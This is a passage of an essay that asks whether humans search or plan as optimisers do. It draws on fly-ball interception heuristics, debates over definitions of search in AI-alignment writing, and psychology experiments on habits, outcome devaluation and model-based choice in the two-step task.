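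Chapman proposed this strategy in 1968. Postma and colleagues (2017), in *Judging a Fly Ball's Catchability*, describe it as the most widely accepted account of how people run to catch balls that come straight at them. For balls hit to one side, Chapman added a second rule, which Belousov and colleagues (2016) restate as keeping the ball's bearing constant. Brown University (2010) reported an experiment in which volunteers chased balls in a virtual environment. Its researchers concluded that the volunteers cancelled out changes in the speed of the climb, as Chapman had proposed, and that prediction has little to do with catching a fly ball.

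Psychologists call simple interception rules like these, which use a single input over and over, the "gaze heuristic". Hamlin's history of them, *The Gaze Heuristic* (2017), includes predators chasing prey and the Royal Air Force's fighter command, which discovered the technique by accident just before the Second World War. According to Tom Stafford's *Interception at 10,000 miles an hour*, engineers built a similar constant-angle strategy into guided missiles after the war. A fielder running for a ball may therefore work much as Demski supposed a missile does.

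If the account is right, the fielder adjusts to gusts of wind without searching, because the fielder's brain never compares one landing point or running path with another. The walker who keeps one hand on the maze wall also copes with changes without searching. The fielder still looks like an optimiser to an observer, because the fielder is trying to catch the ball, adjusts to the wind and ends up in one of the few places where a catch is possible.

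The rule doesn't cover everything a fielder does. Brown University introduced its finding with Willie Mays's catch in the 1954 World Series, but Mays turned his back on that ball and ran to the fence. He couldn't steer by the ball's image while looking away, so he must have briefly relied on an estimate of where it was going. Even this need not have been search, since a fielder can estimate a single landing point without comparing alternatives. Postma and colleagues point out that the rule also doesn't explain how fielders judge which balls are close enough to be worth running for.

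Gigerenzer and Gray (2017) generalise from cases like this. They compare decision making to a toolbox of heuristics, and say intelligence consists in picking the right one for the job. This leaves open how people pick a heuristic. They might compare several, or a familiar cue might bring one to mind.

### Counting candidates

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) defines search as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best one. Under this definition, a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers. Gradient descent and A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, are near the top of the scale because they typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems. A thermostat is at the bottom. Vendrov guesses that human problem solvers evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly and rely on abstractions and analogies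 for the rest, and calls this "not very search-like".

Vendrov had a good reason to count. The post is about what gradient descent is likely to produce, and a network has only a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Evaluating each candidate uses computation that could have gone into better heuristics. Vendrov therefore expected little search in trained networks, except perhaps on tasks such as randomised mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn.

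If we define search by this count, however, Ruth is most search-like when she times all 81 routes and hardly search-like when she times two, although she uses the same table and reaches the same answer. Oddly, this means she searches less as she gets better at it. Vendrov noticed this too, remarking that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a bad option and would simply be perfect control.

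Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had discussed the same fact in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976) and drawn a different lesson from it. They described a problem as a test for solutions and a generator of possible ones. Chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred, because they generated only moves that were likely to matter. Newell and Simon concluded that search is fundamental to intelligent problem solving, but that the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence.

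Newell and Simon counted even school algebra as search. To solve AX + B = CX + D, one subtracts CX from both sides, then subtracts B, then divides by A − C. Each step changes the previous expression to look more like a solution, so they saw the process as a search tree with only one branch at every point. Gauss-Jordan elimination solves several equations at once by similar steps, but Vendrov found it strange to call this search because it never evaluates any possibilities.

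Vendrov seems to be right about the algebra under the 2019 definition. A pupil who follows the steps never compares values of X to see which scores best, so the procedure isn't a search for high scorers. A system that does compare candidates and acts on the result meets the search requirement whether it compares two or two million, so a process with more candidates doesn't necessarily fit the definition better.

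The raw number of candidates also exaggerates the gap between people and algorithms. Picking the best of 32 candidates takes 5 bits of selection, and picking the best of a million takes about 20. By this measure, someone who compares a few dozen options does roughly a quarter as much selecting as an algorithm that compares a million, even though the algorithm compares about thirty thousand times as many.

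Vendrov's better argument is about how much of the optimising the search itself does. Vendrov thought a network that took five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters would not be very search-like, because whatever had set its starting point would have done nearly all the optimising. Barnett said much the same about the heuristics that bring three or four options to mind. Still, search can change the outcome even when its share is small. Choosing one route out of 81 takes about 6.3 bits, and Ruth's final comparison between two complete routes supplies only one of those bits, but without that comparison she would have taken the 40-minute route.

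Vendrov also doubted that search explains why humans are so much more capable than other species, and instead credited language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations. A commenter replied that people built steam engines without being bred over generations to be better steam engineers. Both could be right, since inventors can learn most of what they know from earlier generations and still have to work out how to combine it.

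### Taking in a goal and returning a plan

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Vendrov that people seldom list complete solutions and evaluate each one, but he didn't think this made them poor examples of search, and he answered with a different definition. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) defines a general-purpose search process as one that takes a goal or problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves the goal or scores well on it. Such a process is retargetable, meaning that we can give it a new goal and get a plan for it without retraining the process.

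The post opens with a man called Benito, whose job over a couple of years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting a website's moderation policies and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. He did most of the tasks on Wentworth's list only once, so he can't have learned a separate routine for each.

Wentworth's example of how people do this is planning a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores around town but the calendar is nearly full, so it makes sense to find a free slot first and then pick a store near whatever comes before or after it. Frozen food has to go straight into the freezer, so the slot should come just before going home, probably towards the end of the day. Each step deals with a constraint that eliminates a large number of possible trips at once, and the planner never lists whole trips and compares them.

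Starting with the calendar is an example of relaxation, which Ruth also used when she ignored the walking. The planner drops most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the answer as a guide to the full one. In a maze, for example, the shortest way out if we ignore the walls is a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful hint about which corridor to try first. Heuristics are usually narrow, so Wentworth had to explain how a general planner could depend on them. One answer is that relaxation can produce new heuristics for new problems. The other is that many heuristics depend more on the situation than on the goal. A busy person does well to look for a free slot first, whether planning a workout, a holiday or a shopping trip.

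Retargetability is also useful within a single problem. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner might first look for a route to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A planner that accepts any destination can therefore use the same method on each part of the journey. Vendrov found these arguments fairly persuasive and came to think it substantially more likely that trained networks would contain something like A*.

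The grocery trip is only an illustration. Wentworth thought that most of this reasoning happens subconsciously. If so, people can't simply observe themselves doing it, and it would take experiments to show that they plan in this order.

Several commenters thought the definition was too broad. One complained that it seemed to admit lookup tables and every other way of solving problems. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work only for a small number of problems. This makes a lookup table unlikely but doesn't quite rule it out. If Ruth could receive any combination of 20 errands, there would be 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, and nobody memorises that many routes. But a computer could store them all and appear to plan while only looking up answers.

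Direct calculation is harder to classify. Oliver Sourbut gave the example of the standard method for fitting a straight line to data, which finds the best line for any of a great many sets of points in one calculation. On a generous reading, the method satisfies Wentworth's definition, but Sourbut considered it a powerful heuristic and reserved "search" for processes that propose something and then evaluate it.

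On Sourbut's account, there may still be some searching around the calculation. A statistician recognises the kind of problem, recalls the method, judges that it will work, and applies it. An experienced statistician's first proposal is usually good enough, but if there had been too many variables for the method, the statistician would have rejected it and thought of something else. A skilled person can therefore be searching even when they consider only one option, provided that they would have rejected it had it been bad. This also helps with the objection to Vendrov's count, because practice can reduce the number of proposals to one without removing the check.

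Leon Lang wondered whether Wentworth had only hidden the listing of candidates. If the planner asks a computer which stores are open, the computer still has to go through its database. Wentworth agreed that listing is fine for small subproblems, but it fails on large ones, where good solutions are a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so most of the work is breaking a large problem into small ones. Wentworth and Vendrov therefore differ less than their definitions suggest. Both can accept that the grocery planner compares a few time slots and then a few stores, but they disagree about whether the reasoning that made those short lists possible is part of the search.

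### When the candidates aren't plans

In *Searching for Search* (2022), Nicholas Kees and janus also measured optimisation in bits, then asked where the bits come from. A system can get some by comparing candidates, but it can also get many by describing the problem in a way that excludes most of the bad candidates.

Chess masters remember positions better than novices because they see familiar groups of pieces as single units. Their advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Kees and janus inferred that a master's concepts leave out most possible arrangements, so good positions make up a larger share of what remains. A master who searches among these concepts still compares candidates, but the candidates may look nothing like a list of legal moves.

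People can also search among constraints. A chess player might look for threats, because every successful plan has to deal with them. Somebody planning a long journey can book a flight and work out how to get to the airport before settling many other details. What people consider in such cases may not be solutions. For example, Ruth's first 12 comparisons were of single queues, and she had not yet put together a route. An experimenter who looked inside her head only for complete routes would have missed most of her planning.

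This account is plausible, but it makes search much harder to rule out. If candidates can be threats, queues or private concepts, a researcher who finds no candidates may have looked for the wrong kind. Hudson tried to define search in a way that covered every variety, including searches that work backwards from a good outcome, and called the result "useless" because it was too broad to guide anyone examining a network. Hudson suggested looking instead for the parts of a search, such as generating, evaluating, comparing and eliminating options.

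### Four testable marks

Hudson's approach also suits the human case, since researchers can test for a part of search without first agreeing on a complete definition. Four marks of search follow from the cases above:

- The system represents several candidates before it acts. These may be partial plans, and a skilled searcher may sometimes need only one. Two recent checklists include something similar. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists the extension of several partial plans in parallel among the signs of planning in a trained network, and *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) includes the question of whether internal monitoring could reveal a system considering multiple alternatives.
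- It evaluates candidates before acting on them. Ruth can reject a route without walking it, whereas a thermostat only responds to the temperature that it measures.
- Its choice depends on the evaluation. If somebody falsely tells Ruth that the queue at the harbour chemist is 30 minutes long, she should go to the one at the station instead. It isn't enough to find a signal that resembles an evaluation. Kees and janus give the example of researchers who could read "king safety" from the inside of a chess network, but might really have been picking up something that goes along with it, such as the number of pieces on the board.
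- It is retargetable. If Ruth's feet hurt and she wants to walk as little as possible, she should be able to see at once that she can do everything in one district. Her stored route would still send her from the old town to the harbour. A very large table or a general formula could also pass this test, so it is good evidence of search only alongside the other marks.

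## Is most human behaviour habit rather than planning?

Barnett's case against calling humans optimisers rested on what people do most of the time, and psychologists have tried to measure how much of that behaviour is habit. A habit is a response that a learned cue triggers regardless of how much the person currently values its outcome. A goal-directed action depends on the result the person expects and how much they currently want it.

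Someone who has taken sugar in their coffee for years might decide to give it up. If they still reach for the sugar whenever they see a full cup, they are acting from habit. If they stop, their behaviour is under goal-directed control. An observer could not have told the difference before the decision, because the habit and the goal both led them to add sugar.

People don't always act on their habits. *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?* (Gardner, Rebar and colleagues, 2024) defines a habit as a process in which a cue automatically triggers an impulse to act. The person follows that impulse unless a stronger one competes with it. The coffee drinker might therefore keep the habit for months without once acting on it.

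### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists separate habits from goal-directed actions with a test called outcome devaluation. They train an action with a reward, make the reward unwanted, and see whether the action stops.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, by making them ill after they ate it, and gave the others an aversion to the free food. When the researchers returned the rats to the lever, which no longer produced food, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

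The lever produced no food in this last test, so the rats could not learn there that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought this food and that this food was bad. The free food controlled for other ways illness might reduce pressing, since both groups had been ill and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong.

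In 1985 Dickinson reported that this result depends on training. After a little training, rats pressed less once the food had lost its value, but after a lot of training they pressed regardless. Dickinson thought this was due to more than repetition. Because a well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, it no longer experiences what happens when it presses less, and it may lose track of the connection between pressing and eating. Rats with only a little training also kept pressing after the food lost its value if the amount of food had never depended much on how fast they pressed.

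An animal can behave quite precisely while being insensitive to the value of the outcome. *Stimulus control of habits* describes an experiment in which each of two stimuli signalled which of two levers rats should press. Rats that the food pellets had made ill still chose the right lever for each stimulus, and pressed it as much as the other rats did. They pressed less than the others only when pressing produced pellets again. Like Barnett's key-collecting agent, they were competent at a task without checking whether its result was worth having.

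### How much of the day is habitual?

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, sent phone prompts to 105 adults in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week. Each prompt asked people what they were doing, how far they had started it without conscious thought, how automatically they were doing it, and how much they had wanted to do it (Rebar, 2025, *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*). Of all the actions reported, people had started 65% out of habit and were carrying out 88% habitually, and 76% were in line with their intentions.

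The first two figures differ because starting an action out of habit is different from carrying it out by habit. In Gardner and colleagues' example, somebody may step into the shower every morning without deciding to, or they may decide to have a shower and then wash automatically.

Habit and intention also overlap. According to the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study* (2025), 46% of the actions were both started by habit and in line with intentions. The other proportions follow by subtraction:

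| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| Started out of habit | 46% | 19% |
| Not started out of habit | 30% | 5% |

So fewer than one in five actions began out of habit and didn't match what the person intended. Barnett seems right that people seldom deliberate before they act, but they still usually do what they intend.

These percentages count actions, and some actions are much larger than others. The most common answers, according to CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* (2025), were work, study or volunteering (21.7%), domestic tasks and childcare (17.9%) and screen time (17.2%). An accountant might sit down at her desk at nine out of habit, then spend the morning working out how a client can avoid bankruptcy. *Some habits are more work than others* reports that people use more deliberate strategies for complex behaviours than for simple ones, even when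 the behaviour is an established habit.

People may also underestimate how much of their behaviour is habitual. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied helping behaviour in 809 adults and coffee drinking in 112 American students. The strength of people's habits predicted what they did at least as well as inner states such as mood, but people mostly attributed their behaviour to the inner states. If Rebar's participants made the same mistake, habit starts more than 65% of actions.

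Self-reports can also overstate how much behaviour is habit. People can report that they didn't consciously think before acting, but not whether their brain compared options without their noticing. Wentworth suspected that most of the reasoning behind a trip to the grocery store is unconscious. A person might also feel that they are acting automatically, yet stop at once if the outcome lost its appeal, so the action would not be a habit by the devaluation test.

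Self-reports do sometimes predict who will fail that test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment in which people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, habit strength did not predict how much stale popcorn they ate.

### Trying to create habits in the laboratory

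If people form habits as rats do, researchers should be able to produce one by making them repeat an action often enough. Tricomi and colleagues appeared to have done this in 2009, with 31 people in a brain scanner. When one image appeared, they pressed a key that sometimes earned them M&Ms. Another image went with a different key and corn chips. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant. When the images came back, without any rewards, the one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

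de Wit and colleagues hoped to build on this result. They ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, and in none of them did extra training reliably make people less sensitive to the value of the outcome.

| People | Task | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The researchers disconnected one of two electrodes |
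| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | They removed one of two earpieces |
| 43 | Press a key to win coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | They announced that some coins now cost points |
| 64 | Tricomi's snack task, in New York | 1 or 3 days | People ate their fill of one snack |
| 51 | Tricomi's snack task, in Amsterdam | 1 or 3 days | People ate their fill of one snack |

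In the shock experiment, people mostly stopped pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist but kept pressing the one for the other wrist. In the New York experiment, the three-day group had pressed the keys 8,642 times on average and the one-day group 1,897 times, yet both cut back on the unwanted snack by about the same amount. In each of the two snack experiments, the data were nearly four times as likely if extra training made no difference as if it did.

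The Amsterdam experiment is also relevant to the phone survey. People who had trained for three days agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", but they were just as ready to stop. Their actions apparently came to feel more automatic without becoming insensitive to the outcome.

The scanner may explain the failures, since it is noisy and perhaps stressful, and stress may favour habits. Gera and colleagues therefore repeated the task in a scanner, while Pool and colleagues repeated it at several laboratories. Neither team found an effect of training. But when they looked at individuals, they found that most people in both the one-day and three-day groups had not adjusted to the loss of value. They concluded that the task creates habits within a single day, so two more days of training add little.

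If that were right, people would fall into habits remarkably easily. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, thought it more likely that many participants still wanted the food. They knew that nobody would make them eat what they won. They might have wanted some for later, or might have stopped eating before they were full because they were embarrassed or in a hurry.

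The researchers replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds that counted towards a cash payment. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three, then announced a crisis in which collecting gold would cost money. Both groups cut back sharply on gold. A statistical analysis classed 71 of the 107 students as strong adjusters, and most of the other 36 adjusted somewhat. Strong adjusters made up 77% of those trained for three days but only 56% of those trained for one, the opposite of what habit theory predicts. Perhaps the extra practice left people less confused about the instructions.

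Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed the data from the two snack studies. In both, as in their own experiment, people who still rated the supposedly spoiled reward as pleasant changed their behaviour less. The correlations were 0.20, 0.28 and 0.32, where 1 would mean that the ratings and the behaviour ranked people in exactly the same order. These correlations support the explanation but don't rule out others. Pleasantness ratings are a rough measure of how much somebody wants a snack, so the true relationship may be stronger. The new experiment also changed both the reward and the method of devaluing it, with no snack group for comparison.

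Explaining away habits like this is risky, because if somebody keeps pressing for food they don't want, we can always suggest that they were bored or wanted to please the experimenter. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) quote the psychologist Jan De Houwer's warning that this makes it an "irrefutable claim" that some goal lies behind the behaviour. We had the same problem when we tried to say what a person who keeps changing their mind really wants. Asking people how much they like the reward helps, because their answers might not have matched their behaviour.

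Another kind of test leaves the reward alone and changes what earns it. Psychologists call this contingency degradation. They measure how much an action helps by subtracting the chance of a reward without the action from the chance of a reward with it:

Δ*P* = *P*(reward if you act) − *P*(reward if you don't)

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, trained students to press keys for coins. During training, pressing had a 60% chance of bringing a reward each second and not pressing brought nothing, so Δ*P*, the difference between the two probabilities, was 0.6. In the test, the chance stayed at 60% for pressing but rose to 90% for not pressing, so Δ*P* was −0.3. Over a two-minute block, a student who pressed every second would earn about 72 rewards, and one who never pressed would earn about 108.

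The researchers ran three experiments, with 50, 57 and 147 students, and registered their plans in advance. Each student practised with one symbol four times as much as with another. In the first experiment, students pressed in 90% of the seconds during training and 38% during the test for the heavily practised symbol, compared with 88% and 36% for the other. The researchers saw a hint of an effect when they counted only each person's first test, so they made the third experiment large enough to confirm it, but the hint did not reappear.

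Many of the students who kept pressing thought that pressing still helped. They were acting on a goal but had not noticed that the rules were different. A route planner with an old map would make the same kind of mistake, even though it searches for a route.

### Half a second to respond

The clearest laboratory evidence of habits in people comes from tasks that give them very little time to respond. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) taught people a different response to each of four stimuli, in either a single session or four days of practice. They then swapped the correct responses for two of the stimuli. When people had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, they often gave the old response, especially after four days of practice. When they had longer, the extra practice made no difference.

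Luque and colleagues found something similar after three days of training. When an outcome lost its value and people had to switch to a different response, they were slower to respond correctly, and more training slowed them further. This happened when they had half a second or less to respond, but not when they had four seconds. In a later study by Martínez-López and colleagues, people who had practised more needed extra time even when they got the new response right.

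These experiments suggest that people had formed habits through training but suppressed them when they had time. That could explain the earlier failures, since participants in the snack task could press or not press whenever they liked. The tasks also differ in that people only have to hold back in the snack task, but must make a different movement in Hardwick's. Du and Haith (2025) found that choosing and preparing a response becomes habitual more readily than deciding whether to respond.

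The evidence is still narrow. *Assessing the Validity Evidence for Habit Measures Based on Time Pressure* identifies only two laboratory tasks, including Hardwick's, in which people have shown stronger habits after more training. Three or four days is also short compared with the time habits take to form in daily life, which averaged 66 days and ranged from 18 to 254 in one diary study cited by de Wit and colleagues.

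People might be able to override most of their habits, since daily life rarely gives them less than half a second to choose, but this is a poor guide to how often they do so. In the laboratory, somebody usually tells participants that the gold is now worth less than nothing and then watches what they do. A person coming home from work has no such reminder, and may be tired or thinking about something else.

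It is also difficult to tell from these tests whether a person who persists has a strong habit or weak control over it. In earlier studies, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder were more likely than other people to keep trying to avoid a shock that could no longer reach them. Many researchers took this as a sign of excessive habits. De Wit and colleagues think impaired goal-directed control is a better explanation, partly because the patients' errors in another task were associated with poor knowledge of which response led to which outcome.

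People who have time to override a habit may not use that time to search. In Hardwick's task, the correct answer after the swap was a newer response to the same stimulus, so people could pause and remember it without imagining the results of several responses and choosing the best.

### What a goal-directed action shows about search

Under the previous section's criteria, an ordinary habit does not count as search at the moment of action, because a cue triggers the response and no evaluation of the outcome affects it. A goal-directed action comes closer, because it depends on how much the person wants the expected outcome, much as a route planner's choice depends on its objective.

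Someone can respond to a change in value without comparing any options. If pressing a key makes them think of gold, and gold now means a loss, that may be enough to stop them, even if they never consider another action. They would still be evaluating the action in a minimal way before taking it. On Sourbut's account, a person who proposes one option and would reject it if it were bad is searching, but Vendrov's definition requires several candidates.

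Sometimes even less may be needed. In the experiment with gold and diamonds, people came to dislike both the gold and the image that signalled it. They could have pressed less because the image now looked unpleasant, without working out what the key would do. Adams and Dickinson's rats are harder to explain this way, because both groups had come to dislike a food they received during training. Even so, the rats needed to know only what one lever did.

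Suppose Ruth hears that the harbour grocer has been selling bad fish. If she stops going there, that shows her trips depended on the food she expected to bring home. But she may not have compared the other routes, since she could have just skipped the grocer or gone back to another route she already knew.

The test can also mistake planning for habit. In one study that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues discuss, smokers who had just smoked their fill kept working for cigarettes because they knew they would want more later. Someone who considered only what the smokers wanted at that moment would have called this a habit, but the smokers were thinking further ahead than the test allows for.

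The distinction between habitual and goal-directed action is therefore not the same as the distinction between acting without search and searching. De Wit and colleagues report that people who adjust more when an outcome loses value also tend to make more model-based choices, meaning choices computed from a model of what leads to what, but this does not show how many possibilities they consider. If the phone survey is accurate, at most 35% of actions could have begun with a conscious search. The real figure is probably lower, because people do many things deliberately after thinking of only one option.

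### Habits that start plans, and plans that end in habits

Wood and colleagues object to the assumption that behaviour must be either completely goal-directed or completely unaffected by goals. A single activity can involve both habit and planning. The accountant who sat down out of habit went on to plan, and someone who carefully plans a journey may then drive most of it out of habit.

Bob, the prisoner who plans his escape before bed, might start planning out of habit whenever he gets into his cell. He could truthfully report this in a phone survey, but the habit would not make him any less likely to escape.

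Habits can also be left over from earlier decisions. Gardner and colleagues describe many of them as "locked in" responses, which are still consistent with an intention but no longer need one to trigger them. People who intend to use sunscreen, for example, are more likely to use it if they also have the habit, perhaps because they don't have to remember. Some people also use their habits deliberately. Someone who doesn't feel like exercising may go to the gym anyway, expecting to start their usual routine once they are there.

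In that case, the person chooses which cue to expose themselves to, and the exercise that follows depends on that choice even though they don't deliberate about each part. This fits Hubinger's suggestion that people may search mainly when they revise the heuristics they live by. A survey of single moments could therefore miss much of the effect of search on behaviour, because one decision to join a gym may affect hundreds of later mornings.

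But not every habit has such a history. People also pick up habits by copying their parents, or by repeating whatever worked the first time. Dickinson's well-trained rats had once pressed the lever because they wanted the food, but they may never have compared pressing it with anything else they could do.

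## Can choices show that a person looked ahead?

A devaluation test gives researchers only one chance per person to see whether an action depends on its outcome, because they can spoil a reward only once. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which the value of the outcomes keeps drifting, so every trial repeats the test. They wanted to separate model-based choices, which people compute from a model of what leads to what, from model-free choices, which rely on a stored value for how well an action has turned out before.

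### A win by an unusual route

In the "two-step task", a person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink pair of options 70% of the time and a blue pair 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. The person then picks one option from that pair and either wins money or doesn't. The 70% and 30% stay fixed, but the chance of winning with each of the four options drifts between 25% and 75%, so the best option can change during the task.

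A learner can keep track of how good an option is with a simple rule:

new value = old value + *α* × (reward − old value)

The reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and *α*, the learning rate, sets how far a single result moves the estimate. Both kinds of learner can use this rule for the pink and blue options, but they value the symbols differently. The simplest model-free learner applies the same rule to the symbols, so the value of A rises whenever a trial that began with A ends in a win. A model-based learner calculates the value of each symbol from the options it may lead to:

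value of A = 0.7 × (best pink option) + 0.3 × (best blue option)

value of B = 0.3 × (best pink option) + 0.7 × (best blue option)

Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and *α* is also 0.5. Someone chooses A, lands on the blue pair by a rare transition, picks an option and wins. The value of that blue option rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. A model-free learner also raises the value of A to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5, so they should choose A again. A model-based learner values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675, so they should switch to B, which is more likely to lead back to the blue pair.

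The same reasoning gives a prediction for each kind of trial:

| What just happened | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Stays | Stays |
| Common transition, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, win | Stays | Switches |
| Rare transition, no win | Switches | Stays |

These are only tendencies, since earlier trials also affect the values. But over a couple of hundred trials the two patterns look quite different.

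Daw and colleagues told 17 adults that each symbol led mainly to one pair, but not which pair, and then gave each adult 201 trials. People were more likely to choose a symbol again after a win, as model-free learning predicts. But the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as model-based learning predicts. Seven people clearly showed both effects, seven showed only the effect of winning, and three showed only the model-based effect.

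The researchers then fitted a formula that blends the two sets of values. The median weights were 61% for the model-free values and 39% for the model-based values. After the rare win above, somebody with these weights would value A at about 0.68 and B at 0.57, so they would still lean towards A, but less strongly than a purely model-free learner. The formula kept each person's weight constant throughout, so it could not distinguish a steady blend from planning on only some trials. The 39% therefore does not mean that people planned on 39% of the trials.

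Later studies have usually found a mixture too, though the proportions vary. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) tested people with alcohol use disorder and found an average model-based weight of 0.63.

A low weight is also poor evidence that somebody can't plan, because planning barely raises the win rate in this task. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated model-based and model-free learners tuned to win as often as possible. The model-based learner won 55.7% of the time and the model-free learner 55.8%, while random choices won 50%. Neither did significantly better than a learner that made its first choice at random and used learning only for its second. Kool and colleagues (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, reached the same conclusion from their own simulations.

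In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) therefore varied how useful a model was. Their 140 participants began each trial in one of two starting situations, and both offered routes to the same two places. When the same situation kept coming up, people could repeat whichever choice had just earned a reward. When the situations alternated, they needed to know which option in the new situation led to the place that had been rewarded. Held and colleagues concluded that these demands affect which kind of choice people make. The weights in the original task may therefore partly measure how much effort people thought the task deserved.

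### Habits that look like plans

A learner can produce the model-based pattern without predicting where either symbol leads. Akam and colleagues described one that uses the last result as a cue. It needs four rules:

- After a win on pink, choose A.
- After a win on blue, choose B.
- After no win on pink, choose B.
- After no win on blue, choose A.

If this learner chooses A, lands on blue and wins, it switches to B, as a planner would. It matches the planner in every row of the table above. But its four rules are only habits, which a model-free learner can acquire by trial and error, because a win on blue makes B the better choice next time, whichever pair is producing frequent wins that day.

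This strategy is fairly easy to distinguish from planning, because its choice depends only on the last trial, while a planner's values also reflect earlier ones. Akam and colleagues also built a strategy that is harder to distinguish. It keeps a running estimate of which pair currently gives more reward, then uses a fixed rule to choose a symbol based on that estimate. Its choices looked very similar to a planner's, even over many trials. The researchers could tell the two apart by checking which formula fitted the choices better, but they had simulated ten sessions of 10,000 trials each, and a human participant typically completes only about 200 trials.

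A simplified version of the task, in which planning earns more reward, caused another problem because even the plain model-free learner seemed to plan. A learner that already strongly favours the right symbol is likely to get a common transition and a win, and then to choose that symbol again because of its existing preference. In the analysis, this repeated choice looks like a response to the transition. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a statistical correction removes the error, and found the effect so weak in the original task that they did not think it undermined the earlier human results.

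They also doubted that most people in those studies had used the cleverer habits, because it takes many trials to learn how the location of a win should guide the next choice, and the experimenters had explained the task beforehand. This argument is weaker for people who have had a lot of practice. A demanding second task normally interferes with model-based choices, but it no longer does after substantial extra training. Akam and colleagues suggested that people may by then have replaced planning with a stored rule. Similarly, a driver might take one road home at rush hour and another at all other times without comparing them again. This is amortised optimisation, like Ruth's weekly route, except that the stored answer depends on the situation.

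Experimenters can block these shortcuts by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A starts to lead mostly to blue. Someone following the rule "after a win on blue, choose B" then picks the wrong symbol, while someone who plans only has to update their model of where each symbol leads. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes a task with such reversals.

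### Plans that look like habits

A person who plans on every trial can also appear partly model-free if they have the wrong idea of how the task works. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) simulated planners with faulty models. One treated a particular symbol as unlucky and halved the value of whatever it led to. Another learned quickly after common transitions, with a learning rate of 0.8, and slowly after rare ones, with a rate of 0.2, as a person might if they dismissed rare transitions as flukes. The standard analysis classed both as mixtures of model-based and model-free learning.

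The slow response to rare transitions shows how this happens. Every value again starts at 0.5. If the planner chooses A and wins on pink, the winning option rises to 0.9, which makes A worth 0.78 and B worth 0.62. If it chooses A and wins on blue, that option rises only to 0.6, which makes A worth 0.53 and B worth 0.57. So the planner favours A by 0.16 after a win that follows a common transition, but favours B by only 0.04 after a win that follows a rare one. Averaged over the two, winning makes it more likely to repeat its choice, which is the usual sign of model-free learning, even though this planner never stored a value for A.

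*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how Feher da Silva and Hare came to suspect such muddles by accident. They had designed a version of the task to study habits, and found that rewards sometimes had a negative effect, which neither kind of learning could explain. They decided that people had misunderstood the task, and replaced the abstract instructions with a story. In one version, people played a musician who travelled by magic carpet to one of two mountains and rubbed lamps there, hoping that a genie would pay for a song. The story explained why the carpet sometimes landed on the wrong mountain. A second version used spaceships, and both versions kept the probabilities of the original task.

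The median model-based weight was 0.76 with the carpet story and 0.79 with the spaceship story. It had been 0.39 for Daw's participants and 0.27 for 206 people Kool and colleagues tested. Feher da Silva and Hare had expected the stories to reduce confusion but still leave evidence of model-free learning. They concluded in 2020 that people mainly plan in this task.

That conclusion now looks too strong. The two story groups together had only 45 people, and when another team repeated the magic-carpet version with 59 students, their choices showed the mixture again. It remained after the team excluded students who had failed questions about the rules, so confusion doesn't seem to explain all of it. But even students who answered the questions correctly may not have used the right model on every trial.

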